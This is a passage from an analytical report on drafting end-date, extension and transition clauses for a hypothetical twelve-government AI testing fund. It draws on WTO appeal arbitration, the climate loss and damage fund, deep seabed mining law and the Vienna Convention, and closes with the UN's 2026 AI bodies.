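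The board may also need someone else's consent to act. Its trustee agreement with the World Bank allows national and regional organisations to receive money directly if their standards are equivalent to those of development banks, but the process for judging equivalence must be "satisfactory to the Trustee". The board adopted a process, which the Bank reportedly finds too vague. In Manila the members could not agree who should sign small grants to help countries prepare. Having the board's co-chairs sign would have avoided the equivalence test, but members from developed countries objected.

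If the dozen governments want to accept guidance from a future treaty body, they need to put the same promise into their contracts with the trustee and the host. Otherwise the treaty body could instruct the fund's committee to do something that the trustee would not allow.

### Priority for the later treaty

The founders can also agree that their charter will give way to a later treaty. If they don't, and the charter is itself a treaty, Article 30 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties governs how it relates to a later treaty on the same subject. If every member of the charter joins the later treaty, the charter applies only where it is compatible with that treaty. If some don't join, which treaty applies depends on which two states are dealing with each other.

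Suppose the twelve founders' charter forbids them to share test results with outsiders. A later AI treaty has 70 parties, including eight of the founders, and requires them all to share test results with one another.

The later treaty prevails among the eight founders that joined it. The charter still applies between each of those eight and each of the four founders that stayed out, since it is the only treaty they have in common. The four owe nothing under either treaty to the 62 new states. But each of the eight now owes secrecy to the four and disclosure to the 62. Article 30 does not release it from either duty, so it is responsible for breaking one if it performs the other.

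The founders can prevent this by using Article 30(2), under which a treaty prevails over any other that is expressly subject to it. A charter could provide that a member that joins the later treaty may comply with it without breaching the charter. All twelve members would have accepted that term, so the four that stayed out of the later treaty could not complain when the other eight disclosed their results. The later treaty would still not bind the four, because a treaty cannot impose duties on a state without its consent.

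Article 41 instead applies when some parties to an existing treaty want to change it among themselves. They can do so if the treaty provides for it. If the treaty neither provides for the change nor prohibits it, they can make the change only if it does not affect the other parties' rights and duties or depart from a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. They normally have to notify the other parties. Article 41 would restrain a club that formed after an AI treaty existed, but it does not protect states that are still negotiating one, because there is no treaty yet to modify.

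Many parallel institutions are not based on treaties. If the fund consists of a political declaration and a set of contracts, Articles 30 and 41 will not determine whether it or another instrument takes priority, so the fund's own rules have to. The best combination for such a fund is probably a ban on citing it as a precedent, full observer rights for negotiating states and an express priority for the later treaty.

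### An end that depends on an event

A sunset clause needs a trigger, the date or event that activates it. Drafters also have to decide who determines that the trigger has occurred, what happens if members cannot agree, how often they can extend the institution's life, and who may amend the clause. A date is easy to check but may come at a bad time. An event can be tied to the institution's purpose, but people may dispute whether it has happened. A review guarantees only that members will discuss whether the institution should continue.

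The WTO has a working example of an event trigger. Governments that lose a case before a WTO panel can appeal to its Appellate Body, but that body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A losing government can still file an appeal, which leaves the ruling without effect, a practice trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

In April 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and sixteen other participants set up a substitute appeal system, described in the WTO's *Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement Pursuant to Article 25 of the DSU* (2020). Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal between participants. WTO rules already allowed members to settle disputes by arbitration, so the founders did not need the consent of the United States or anyone else outside the group. Any WTO member can join by sending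 a notification.

Paragraph 15 keeps the arrangement in effect "only until the Appellate Body is again fully functional". The phrase is as vague as anything in the climate funds' clause, but it causes less trouble because an annex contains a second test for individual disputes. A party can start an arbitration only if the Appellate Body has fewer than three members on the day the panel gives the parties its final report. An appeal requires three members. Because the test is a simple count, nobody has to vote on whether the body has recovered. Once three members are in office, new cases go back to the Appellate Body, even if participants still disagree about whether a body with four of its seven seats empty is "fully functional".

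An earlier arrangement between Canada and the European Union, published by Global Affairs Canada, was to end when the Appellate Body was "fully composed". That condition is easier to check than "fully functional", since it presumably means that all seven seats are filled.

Both texts share the weakness of naming a particular institution. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that in October 2026 members discussed, among other things, making panel reports final. If a reform abolished appeals, the Appellate Body would never function again and paragraph 15, read literally, would never end the arrangement. Ministers from the participating members now call their goal "a reformed WTO dispute settlement system" in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), so they would presumably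 end the arrangement anyway. Drafters can avoid the problem by describing the successor's job rather than naming it.

The arrangement has grown steadily. Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the total to 62 WTO members, which account for 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The 62 include each EU country separately; if the European Union counts as one, the number of participants has grown from 19 to 35.

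The MPIA has heard few cases. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, a WTO news item from March 2026, reports two resolved appeals. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argues that this is the wrong measure, because participants also promise one another not to appeal into the void. The promise may well have led some governments to settle or accept a ruling, but such cases are hard to identify.

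The event that would end the arrangement seems no closer. On 24 November 2026 a group of 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to fill the vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States refused again. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to. Members also missed their 2024 deadline for reforming the dispute system, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no reported progress on this since December 2024.

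There is little sign that the arrangement has weakened its participants' interest in reviving the Appellate Body, even though it gives them a substitute for disputes among themselves. The United States began blocking appointments before the arrangement existed, and members still ask every month or so for the seats to be filled. Participants also need the Appellate Body for disputes with the United States, which has not joined the arrangement.

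Still, a state outside the arrangement controls the event that would end it, and has shown no wish to bring that event about. This is acceptable for a substitute court, because closing it on a fixed date would only leave its members without a court again. A testing fund with the same kind of trigger could last as long as any major power refused to sign an AI treaty, which might suit the fund's founders.

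### An end after four years

At the 2023 climate conference, states invited the World Bank to host the loss and damage fund for an interim period of four years, subject to conditions and a deadline. Supporters said this would be faster than building a new institution. According to Devex's *World Bank ready to break new ground*, the Bank had until June 2024 to confirm that it could meet the conditions, or the fund's board would start setting up an independent fund. The World Bank's *Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage* (2024) records that the Bank's directors approved the hosting that June and that the Bank submitted the agreements in August. The Bank was willing anyway, so the deadline may not have changed its answer, but it meant that nobody could gain by delaying.

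Under the trustee agreement, published by the World Bank, the four years run from the climate conference at which the board confirms that the conditions can be met, not from the invitation. That conference was COP29, in November 2024. COP33, in 2028, will decide whether the hosting becomes permanent or the fund becomes an independent organisation, according to Climate Funds Update's *Fund for responding to Loss and Damage*.

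The decision-makers here are better placed than those in the Climate Investment Funds, where committees of contributors and recipients judged whether their own fund should close. The parties to the climate treaties will decide after an independent assessment of the Bank's performance, and neither the Bank nor the fund's board can extend the arrangement alone. But Eco-Business' *Jubilation for COP28 loss and damage deal* reported that critics still fear the arrangement will become permanent, because a later conference may invite the Bank to continue if it performs well.

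It is less clear what happens if COP33 cannot agree. A four-year invitation would seem to lapse unless the parties renew it. But Climate Funds Update describes the Bank as interim trustee "until a decision by COP33", which suggests the Bank would stay in place until the parties reached one. Agreement may not be easy. At COP31, in November 2026, the parties adopted 46 decisions but could not agree on an overall political declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*.

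The timetable also favours the Bank. The board will begin discussing the independent review in 2027, according to Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action*, and the parties will decide just as the four years run out. If they chose independence then, they would need a new trustee and a new home for the staff almost at once, so they would probably have to extend the hosting while they arranged both. A decision at the 2027 conference would leave a year for the move.

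The review may also have little to assess. By July 2026 the fund had paid nothing to affected communities, according to ActionAid USA's *Starved for Resources* (2026), which blames much of the delay on the World Bank's arrangements. The dispute over equivalent standards supports that complaint, but the board also caused some of the delay. It had 176 requests worth $2.8 billion, against a start-up budget of $250 million. The board postponed the four requests that were ready for its July meeting so that it could consider a more varied first package. It then moved its October meeting to 15–18 December, so the first approvals will come after more than half of the four years has passed.

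It is safer to set a calendar end date at the start, along with a few dated targets to check at the review, such as a first payment within 18 months. If the term ran from the first payment instead, a host that wanted to stay longer would gain by delaying that payment.

### The default

The default is what happens to an institution if its members cannot agree on a decision. Take a fund whose sixteen members decide by consensus, and suppose that each of them independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking any proposal. A proposal passes only if none of the sixteen blocks it:

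chance of passing = 0.9^16 ≈ 0.19

If the fund continues by default, someone has to propose closing it, and it closes 19 per cent of the time. If it closes by default, someone has to propose keeping it open, and the fund closes the 81 per cent of the time that this proposal fails. The members and their opinions are the same in both cases.

Real votes are rarely independent, because governments consult their allies and respond to the same news. Suppose the sixteen vote as two blocs, contributors and recipients, and each bloc has a 10 per cent chance of blocking. A proposal then passes with probability 0.9^2, or 81 per cent, and the results reverse. The fund closes 81 per cent of the time if continuation is the default and 19 per cent of the time if closure is. If all sixteen always vote together, proposals pass 90 per cent of the time. At the other extreme, each member still blocks only one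 proposal in ten, but the objections are spread so that every proposal meets at least one. No proposal passes, and the default always applies. The default therefore matters most when members object for different reasons and at different times.

The example also assumes that members are equally likely to block closure and continuation. Members that receive money from a fund, or control it, will probably block closure more often than continuation. Suppose each of the 16 members independently has a 30 per cent chance of blocking closure and a 2 per cent chance of blocking continuation. A proposal to close then passes 0.3 per cent of the time (0.7^16), and a proposal to continue passes 72 per cent of the time (0.98^16). The fund almost never closes if continuation is the default, but it closes 28 per cent of the time if closure is the default, which gives critics a real chance of ending it but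 no guarantee.

The WTO's ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software and films, would lapse unless members renewed it by consensus. Members first agreed to it in 1998. If each of today's 166 members independently had a 10 per cent chance of blocking a renewal, about one renewal in 40 million would pass. Yet the ban lasted almost 28 years. It lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Cameroon failed to agree, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Governments evidently coordinate, and many will accept a renewal they dislike to avoid being blamed for ending something.

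The closure default ended the general rule, but it also led to a new parallel institution. By May, 60 members had agreed to a permanent ban among themselves.

An institution can have a closure default even if nobody wrote a sunset clause. Appellate Body members serve fixed terms, and the WTO needs consensus to replace them, so one government could shut the body down by refusing appointments. The founders of an AI fund should check whether a single member could do the same by blocking its director, budget or expert panel.

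### Extensions and amendments

The ban on digital duties shows why a fund that closes by default also needs a limit on extensions. If members can renew an arrangement any number of times, renewal becomes routine and other states plan around it. Allowing only one extension, for a stated period, lets everyone know the latest date on which the fund can approve projects.

Members who want more time can get around the limit by amending the clause, as the Clean Technology Fund's committee did when it replaced its own end-date clause. Amending the clause should therefore be harder than extending the end date. The strictest rule would require the consent of someone outside the fund, such as the treaty body, but the dozen governments have no treaty body. They can instead require unanimity among themselves and give other states time to comment.

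A unanimity rule would let one founder block a short, sensible delay if the fund were due to close a few months before an AI treaty took effect. The single extension exists for such cases, and members should be able to approve it by a large majority.

### The case against a firm end date

A firm end date can damage an institution before it closes. Staff who know their jobs end in 2031 will start looking for new ones in 2029, and specialists in AI testing can find better-paid work at the companies they test. Contributors may hesitate to pay for laboratories that could close soon after they open. An AI company may also see little point in building secure access for a tester that will close in two years. If the treaty talks fail, a useful body will close with nothing to replace it.

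It is hard to establish how large the effects on staff and contributors are, and the evidence from the loss and damage fund is mixed. Some of its contributors have signed agreements to pay in stages until as late as 2028, so the hosting's end date has not stopped them from making commitments over several years. But its first executive director's four-year term began on 1 November 2024, so the fund could lose its director and its host within weeks of each other. The board could have avoided this by choosing a term that ended a year earlier or later.

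The gap is the most serious objection. The Appellate Body's collapse left governments without appeals for months before the interim arrangement existed, and governments that have not joined it still have no appeals. Even a short gap in AI testing could matter if a developer released a dangerous model during it.

Drafters can meet part of each objection. Staff and contributors need an early decision, so members should vote on an extension at least a year before the end date. After that date, the fund can stop starting new projects but keep enough staff to finish tests already under way. Transition rules for the money and projects need their own provisions. If the treaty talks are still going as the date approaches, members can extend the fund. If the talks have failed, members can set up a new fund, invite the states that were outside the old one, and ask contributors to commit again. That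 takes more work than continuing the old fund, but it would give states that never agreed to a permanent fund run by twelve governments another chance to influence it.

Some work should continue even then. If the fund warns governments about dangerous models, its founders should agree, before the fund opens, which national laboratory will take over the warnings.

### A model clause

The following clause assumes that the twelve governments open their fund in 2027.

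> 1. In this clause, "the treaty" means any treaty open to all states that provides for testing AI models.
>
> 2. Members shall not cite the Fund's membership, voting rules or test standards as precedents in negotiations on the treaty. States taking part in those negotiations may attend every meeting of the Fund and add items to its agenda.
>
> 3. A member that joins the treaty may comply with it without breaching this agreement.
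>
> 4. The Fund shall approve no new projects after 31 December 2031, or after a fund under the treaty has paid out $50 million for testing, whichever comes first.
>
> 5. Members may postpone the date in paragraph 4 once, by no more than two years, if three-quarters of them vote to do so before 31 December 2030.
>
> 6. Members may amend this clause only by unanimous agreement and after six months' public notice.

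The phrase "open to all states" prevents the founders from satisfying the clause with a second closed group of their own. "Provides for testing AI models" identifies the treaty by its function, so the clause still applies whatever the treaty and its institutions are called.

"Shall not cite" follows the high seas agreement in prohibiting a particular argument, but it does not stop members from proposing the same rules again. "Every meeting" includes closed ones, and the right to "add items to its agenda" lets an outside state make members discuss the fund's closure even if none of them wants to.

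The words "may comply with it without breaching this agreement" address the conflict that Article 30 leaves open when only some founders join the later treaty. The fund's contracts with its trustee and host need a matching term, because neither is a party to the charter.

The wording "approve no new projects" lets the parallel fund finish its tests. The fixed date ensures that the fund ends even if there is never a treaty, or if the treaty has no fund. The clause uses a figure of $50 million instead of words such as "effective" and "fully functional" because anyone can check the figure in the treaty fund's accounts. It is also high enough that a token first payment would not count. The founders should adjust it to the size of their own fund. Contributors that belong to both funds could slow the treaty fund's payments to keep the parallel fund open, but only until the fixed date.

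The fund can be extended only "once, by no more than two years", and an extension needs the votes of "three-quarters" of the members, or nine of the twelve. If each member independently has a 10 per cent chance of voting against, an extension passes about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent under consensus. Members will therefore usually get the extension if they want it, so the limit on extensions does more than the voting rule to keep the fund temporary. The deadline of "before 31 December 2030" gives staff and contributors a year's notice, and "otherwise the date stands" makes closure the default.

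The words "only by unanimity" let any one founder hold the others to the promise. If all twelve want to delete the clause, no wording can stop them, but "six months' public notice" gives states outside the fund time to object and contributors time to withhold their next payment.

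## Transition rules for money, projects and rights already granted

When the twelve governments' fund stops approving projects, it will still have money in its account, tests under way and laboratories that rely on its decisions. Transition rules determine what happens to money, projects, staff and rights when one institution replaces another. The founders should write these rules before the fund opens, while nobody yet knows who will gain from them.

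### What the rules have to settle

Unspent money can go back to the contributors or on to a successor fund. Returning it favours finance ministries, which may spend it on something else, while passing it on favours states that have a vote in the new fund but had none in the old one. Some governments need their parliament's permission to redirect money, so the original contribution agreements should allow the transfer.

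Projects under way can finish under the old rules, which suits the agencies and recipients, or the successor can review them and change their terms. A review gives new members some influence, but changing a test programme halfway through may waste work already done. The successor could take over each project and leave its terms alone until the next scheduled review.

Loan repayments may arrive for decades after a fund closes. Like unspent money, they can go to the contributors or to a successor. A successor that takes over the loans gets income it did not have to raise, but it also bears the loss if borrowers default.

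If staff transfer automatically, the successor keeps their experience but also inherits the founders' choice of people. Open recruitment gives candidates from other countries a chance but risks losing the few specialists who know how the tests work. One-year contracts for existing staff would give the successor time to recruit openly.

In AI testing, the data may be worth more than the money. If the old fund's host keeps the test records, its government has an advantage over every other member of the successor fund, which must repeat years of work. But a company that agreed to share confidential information with twelve governments has not necessarily agreed to share it with seventy. Two texts on deep-sea mining each address one of these problems. A United Nations draft resolution of 1982 required a temporary commission to hand its property and records to the permanent authority. A 1984 agreement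 among mining states required a government that left to keep other members' commercial information secret. An AI fund needs both provisions, and its contracts with companies must permit the transfer of records.

Rights are the hardest to handle because somebody has usually invested in them. The successor can honour a licence or accreditation, cancel it, or honour it for a limited time. Letting rights granted under old rules continue under new ones is called grandfathering. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, ending a treaty does not affect rights its parties have already acquired through it, unless they agree otherwise. A founding treaty with no rule on existing rights therefore tends to favour the states that hold them. A company's position depends more on its contract and on national law.

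### Dividing $400 million

Suppose the AI fund has received $400 million when it stops approving projects. It has committed $250 million and paid out $100 million of that:

uncommitted = 400 − 250 = $150 million

committed but unpaid = 250 − 100 = $150 million

The trustee holds $300 million, half of which the fund already owes to projects. The transition rule determines who holds each half next. In a run-off, the old fund stays open only to finish its existing projects.

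| Rule | $150 million uncommitted | $150 million committed but unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Return to donors | Contributors, in proportion to their payments | Old trustee, which pays the projects as bills fall due |
| Transfer to a successor | Successor, which chooses new projects | Successor, which must pay the old projects |
| Run-off | Old trustee, as a reserve until the last project ends | Old trustee, which pays the projects as bills fall due |

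Under the first rule, a government that paid in $100 million gets back a quarter of the $150 million in uncommitted money, or $37.5 million. If contributors pass on 40 per cent of their refunds to the successor, it receives $60 million and the other $90 million is lost to AI testing. Contributors could recover the whole $300 million only by cancelling the commitments, which would leave tests half finished and give agencies claims against the fund.

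A full transfer gives the successor $300 million, but the successor can choose how to spend only half of it. Run-off is legally the simplest option because it transfers no contracts, but it leaves $150 million idle for years and keeps the old secretariat operating.

A combination is usually better. The uncommitted money goes to the successor at once, and the old trustee keeps the rest to pay for existing projects. If the treaty talks have failed and there is no successor, the uncommitted money has to go back to the contributors.

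The founders can undermine any of these rules by committing money quickly. If the committee approves another $120 million of projects in its last year, the uncommitted money falls to $30 million and the unpaid commitments rise to $270 million. The trustee still has $300 million, but the founders have decided how to spend nine-tenths of it.

### The deep seabed

Parts of the ocean floor beyond national waters are covered with nodules, mineral lumps containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. In 1970 the UN General Assembly, with American support, declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. Negotiations on a law of the sea treaty opened in 1973. By the end of the decade, mining companies wanted legal protection, but the talks were still going on.

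#### An interim law

In June 1980 the U.S. Congress passed the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* to license American companies until a treaty took effect for the United States. The U.S. government held that mining the deep seabed was a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. The Act bars American citizens from exploring or mining there without a licence or permit from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

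Congress left the negotiators some time by barring NOAA from issuing exploration licences before July 1981 and from allowing commercial mining before January 1988. But it also rewarded companies that had moved early by giving priority to those already exploring. Where their claims overlapped, NOAA had to consider who had started first and how much each had spent.

In a separate title of the Act, on the transition to a treaty, Congress declared that existing operators should be able to continue without "significant new economic burdens" that would make their work unviable. If a treaty takes effect for the United States, NOAA must try to keep these operations going, as far as the treaty allows, and tell Congress within a year whether it has succeeded. But section 204 rules out any duty to compensate a company whose investment loses value. The companies got a political promise but kept the financial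 risk, which seems fair while states have not agreed who may grant the rights.

Congress put a time limit on the promise to share seabed mining revenue with other countries, but not on the power to license mining. It created a tax on the mining, and the revenue would go into a trust fund to be shared under the future treaty. The Senate Finance Committee's *Title V of the Deep Seabed Mineral Resources Act* gives the rate in the Senate's version as 0.75 per cent of the metals' value. If no treaty bound the United States within ten years, Congress could use the money for any purpose. Congress repealed the tax in 1997, according to notes in the U.S. Code.

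#### Mutual recognition

An American licence is worth little if a German company can mine the same spot. The Act therefore lets NOAA recognise licences from countries that have compatible laws and recognise American licences. Britain's Deep Sea Mining (Temporary Provisions) Act (Hansard, 1982) of 1981 had a similar provision.

In September 1982 Britain, the United States, France and West Germany signed an *Agreement Concerning Interim Arrangements Relating to Polymetallic Nodules*. A British minister told Parliament that its main purpose was to encourage companies to settle overlapping claims among themselves (Hansard, 1982). Mining consortia reached two such settlements in 1983.

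The four governments and Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands then signed a *Provisional Understanding regarding deep seabed matters* (1984), published in the United Nations Treaty Series. They agreed not to license any area that another member had already licensed, and to allow no mining before 1988. Other states could join only with the consent of every member. The agreement has no end date, but a member can leave on 180 days' notice.

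Under paragraph 15, a without-prejudice clause, the agreement does not affect its members' positions on the UN convention. That may have been legally accurate, but in practice eight governments were dividing up sites that most of the world wanted to put under international control. The marine policy researchers Broadus and Hoagland considered whether such arrangements would help carry out the convention or grow into a rival "mini-treaty".

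#### Pioneer investors

The UN conference adopted the convention on 30 April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions, according to the conference's Final Act. The United States had asked for the vote and voted against. The convention put deep seabed mining under a new International Seabed Authority.

In the same vote, the conference adopted Resolution II, which protected "pioneer investors" who had begun work before the convention took effect. One delegate called this a "great concession" by the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, according to the United Nations record of the debate.

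To qualify for this protection, an investor generally had to have spent at least $30 million on seabed work before 1983, or before 1985 if it came from a developing country. It received an exclusive right to explore, but not to mine, and had to give up half of its area within eight years. It also had to identify a second site of equal estimated value, which the Authority could keep for itself or for developing countries.

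The first pioneer investors were France, India, Japan and the Soviet Union. The sixth, the Interoceanmetal Joint Organization, represented Bulgaria, Cuba, Czechoslovakia, Poland and the Soviet Union, and asked for 150,000 square kilometres. France and Japan had also signed the 1984 agreement, so they had protection whichever system prevailed.

According to the United Nations text, Resolution II was to end when the convention entered into force, but the Authority then had to "recognize and honour" the rights granted under the resolution. Drafters of an interim scheme can likewise write separate rules for ending the scheme and for the rights it has granted.

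#### The rewritten mining rules

By 1994 the convention had 61 ratifications, nearly all from developing countries. The industrial countries stayed out because they considered its mining rules "dirigiste, bureaucratic and extremely costly", in the words of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision*. The convention was due to enter into force that November without most of the countries that had the technology to mine or the money to pay for the Authority.

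Informal talks began in 1990, and the General Assembly adopted a new agreement in July 1994. The vote was 121 to 0 with 7 abstentions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). The State Department explained the changes in a letter printed in the U.S. Senate's *United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea* (1994). The agreement removed production limits and the duty to transfer technology. It guaranteed the United States a seat on the Authority's executive body and gave the main contributors a veto over financial decisions. Companies with American licences could keep their sites on terms "similar to and no less favorable than" the best that earlier claimants had received.

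States could apply the agreement provisionally before ratifying it, so the old mining rules never had to operate. Provisional application would have ended on 16 November 1998 if too few industrial countries had joined by then, but enough did, and the agreement entered into force in 1996. The United States signed it, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate with the convention in October 1994, but the Senate has never approved either.

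#### How far the licences shaped the result

The clause on American licence holders would make no sense without the 1980 Act, so the licences clearly affected the transition terms. Their effect on the other changes is much less certain. The State Department attributed the new willingness to negotiate to the end of the Cold War and growing reliance on free markets. The industrial countries' strongest means of pressure was refusing to join, and they could have done that without issuing any licences.

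The licences may have made that refusal easier, since a government could tell its companies that their claims were safe. But metal prices were too low to make mining worthwhile, so the companies did not mine and this alternative to the treaty brought in no income. Without the licences, the 1994 agreement would probably have contained most of the same rules on voting, money and technology.

The case that national laws influenced Resolution II is stronger. The resolution followed the American and British laws within two years, and the developing countries regarded it as a concession. But companies had begun exploring before either law existed, and the money they had spent might have been enough to win them some protection without those laws.

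The offer to American licence holders did not bring the United States into the treaty. Other major industrial countries joined, but they had also gained better voting rules and lower costs, so protecting old claims was at most one of their reasons for joining.

#### The Act since 2025

The American law, which Congress had meant to be temporary, remained in force, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up its reviews of seabed mining. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, was forum-shopping when its subsidiary applied for a permit under the Act that month. The company had explored the Pacific under contracts from the International Seabed Authority, but the Authority still had no finished rules for commercial mining, as Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains.

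In January 2026 NOAA began accepting a single application for an exploration licence and a mining permit. The Metals Company applied under this procedure for about 65,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico, up from 25,000 in 2025, according to Marine Technology News' *NOAA Determines TMC USA’s Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). In May NOAA certified a separate application to explore another 122,000 square kilometres. Other companies have also applied. One of them, Deep Sea Minerals, passed an early stage of review in June, according to Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

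The decision on The Metals Company's combined application is due by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) points out that NOAA will decide only whether to certify the application, which would not yet allow any mining. If NOAA certifies it, the agency must still publish an environmental impact statement, take public comments and make a final decision. The company expects the process to finish by the end of March 2027, according to the Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*.

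A court could slow the process. Two conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September over its certification of an exploration application. They argue that the agency failed to release documents the public had a right to see (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

#### An interim law with no end date

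Congress wrote the Act partly to encourage a treaty. Forty-six years later, that treaty has about 170 parties. It was meant to supersede the Act's licensing power once it took effect for the United States, but the Senate has never consented to ratification, so companies can still use the Act to bypass the treaty.

Supporters of mining under the Act reply that the Authority has had three decades to write its rules, and that American industry wants metals that do not come through China. China refined 78 per cent of the world's cobalt in 2024. An end date in the Act would have removed an option that the current government values. It would also have obliged that government to ask Congress for a new law, and Congress would have had to consider the treaty that most other countries had since joined.

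Which provisions expire also matters. If the whole Act had expired in 1990, its ban on unlicensed mining would have ended too. Under the American government's view of the high seas, its citizens could then have mined without any permit or environmental review. Congress could instead have kept the ban and ended only NOAA's power to issue new licences. American companies would then have needed either the United States to join the treaty or a licence from another country, which would have given them a reason to lobby the Senate for ratification.

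Licences issued now could also make a later settlement harder. The Act's promise of continued operation covers any company that starts work before the treaty binds the United States, including one that gets its permit in 2027. If the Senate ever considers joining, the other parties may have to honour a second group of claims.

### The Adaptation Fund changes treaties

A transition can go much more smoothly when the same states control both the old and the new arrangements. In 2001 the parties to the UN climate convention created the Adaptation Fund, which served the Kyoto Protocol by helping developing countries cope with climate change. Part of its income came from a 2 per cent share of the credits issued to Clean Development Mechanism projects. When the Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto as the main climate treaty, the fund needed a new treaty to serve.

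In Katowice in December 2018, the parties decided that the fund would serve the Paris Agreement from 1 January 2019 and would keep serving the Kyoto Protocol until income from the Paris Agreement's own carbon market became available. Until then, it could also keep any income from Kyoto credits. It carried over about 80 projects, to which it had committed more than $500 million. Its board and trustee stayed in place, and no project had to apply again.

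The overlap prevented a funding gap and avoided the need to divide the fund's money between the treaties. Most Kyoto parties had also joined the Paris Agreement, and the two groups met at the same conference, so they could adopt matching decisions. An AI fund run by twelve governments would lack this advantage if the later treaty had seventy parties with different views on testing.

The Clean Development Mechanism's credits caused more trouble, because governments and companies already owned them. Some countries wanted to count old credits towards their Paris targets. Others objected that this would let governments meet new promises with past emission cuts, many of which had never been real.

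In Glasgow in 2021, the parties agreed that governments could use old credits only from projects registered since the start of 2013, and only towards their first national targets under the Paris Agreement. Analysts estimated at the time that up to about 320 million credits would carry over, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide. Requests to move existing projects to the new market were due by the end of 2023, and most projects that moved could use their old calculation methods only until the end of 2025.

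### Protecting old rights without starting a rush

Grandfathering can bring in a state that would otherwise refuse a treaty. Suppose the treaty is worth 50 to a state but would cancel rights worth 70 to its companies. Joining would leave the state 20 worse off. Protecting the rights in full would leave it 50 better off, but partial protection is enough. If the companies keep their rights for a few years and so save 30 of the 70, the state is still 10 better off by joining. The less the treaty protects existing rights, the more of the benefit remains for states whose companies hold none.

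The difficulty is that companies can see this coming. Suppose the AI fund accredits testing laboratories, and a laboratory expects its accreditation to bring in $40 million over ten years if a later treaty protects it. It thinks there is an even chance of that, and applying costs $5 million:

expected gain = 0.5 × 40 − 5 = $15 million

The laboratory will apply even if it has no plans to test anything before the treaty. If enough laboratories did this, the treaty body would inherit a list of approved laboratories that it did not choose.

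A time limit makes accreditation worth less. If accreditation remains valid for only two of the ten years, it is worth about $8 million, and an applicant would expect to lose $1 million (0.5 × 8 − 5). A spending requirement, like the $30 million in Resolution II, discourages applicants with no real plans. A laboratory that has to buy $30 million of equipment it doesn't need would expect to lose $15 million. But the requirement also favours rich applicants, which is presumably why developing countries got two more years to meet it.

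Cut-off dates work best when they are already in the past. The Glasgow cut-off was almost nine years in the past when the parties agreed on it, so nobody could rush to register a project in time. If states announce a future date, they encourage the rush they want to prevent. But a past date can hurt people who invested in good faith after it. If that risk deters honest laboratories in a fund's early years, the fund will not test much.

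The AI fund can avoid most of this conflict by granting only temporary rights from the first day. A laboratory then knows what it is getting before it spends anything. Models that developers released under earlier rules raise a different problem, because a dangerous model stays dangerous however old its approval is. For money, records and laboratories, the founders could add four paragraphs to the model clause on the end date:

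> 7. In any calendar year, the Fund shall commit no more than a fifth of the money it has received since it opened.
>
> 8. When the Fund stops approving projects, the trustee shall keep enough money to pay existing commitments and pass the rest to a fund under the treaty. If there is no such fund, the trustee shall return the rest to contributors in proportion to their payments.
>
> 9. The Fund shall give its test records to the treaty's testing body once that body accepts the same duties of confidentiality.
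>
> 10. A laboratory's accreditation ends three years after the Fund grants it, or one year after the treaty body begins to accredit laboratories, whichever comes first. The laboratory has no claim to compensation.

In the $400 million example, paragraph 7 would have limited the last year's commitments to $80 million instead of $120 million, leaving a successor $70 million to spend as it chose. The limit applies every year because the fund may have to stop early if the treaty's own fund starts paying for tests before 2031.

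Paragraph 8, like paragraph 3, needs a matching term in the fund's contracts. Under paragraph 9, the treaty body cannot get the records until it can protect them, so companies have less reason to withhold information from the fund. The one-year overlap in paragraph 10 gives laboratories time to apply under the new rules while testing continues.

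## Judging the parallel AI bodies and funds of 2026

By the end of 2026, governments and companies had set up several AI bodies outside the United Nations. The tests for the twelve governments' hypothetical fund also apply to these bodies, but the first question is what the bodies could prejudice.

### The UN track

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325, including the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They assess evidence on AI's capabilities and risks but may not prescribe policy. The panel released a preliminary report in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

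The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss the subject. The International Telecommunication Union (2026), the UN agency for telecommunications, announced the first session for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The second will take place in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate beyond that.

Neither is a treaty body. The international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras argues on an international law blog that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding rules, and says nobody at the UN is discussing an AI treaty.

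*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (Al Jazeera, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks backed by independent oversight. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The deadline falls about six months after the Dialogue's last authorised session. To meet the deadline, the General Assembly would have to give the Dialogue a new task or open a separate negotiation.

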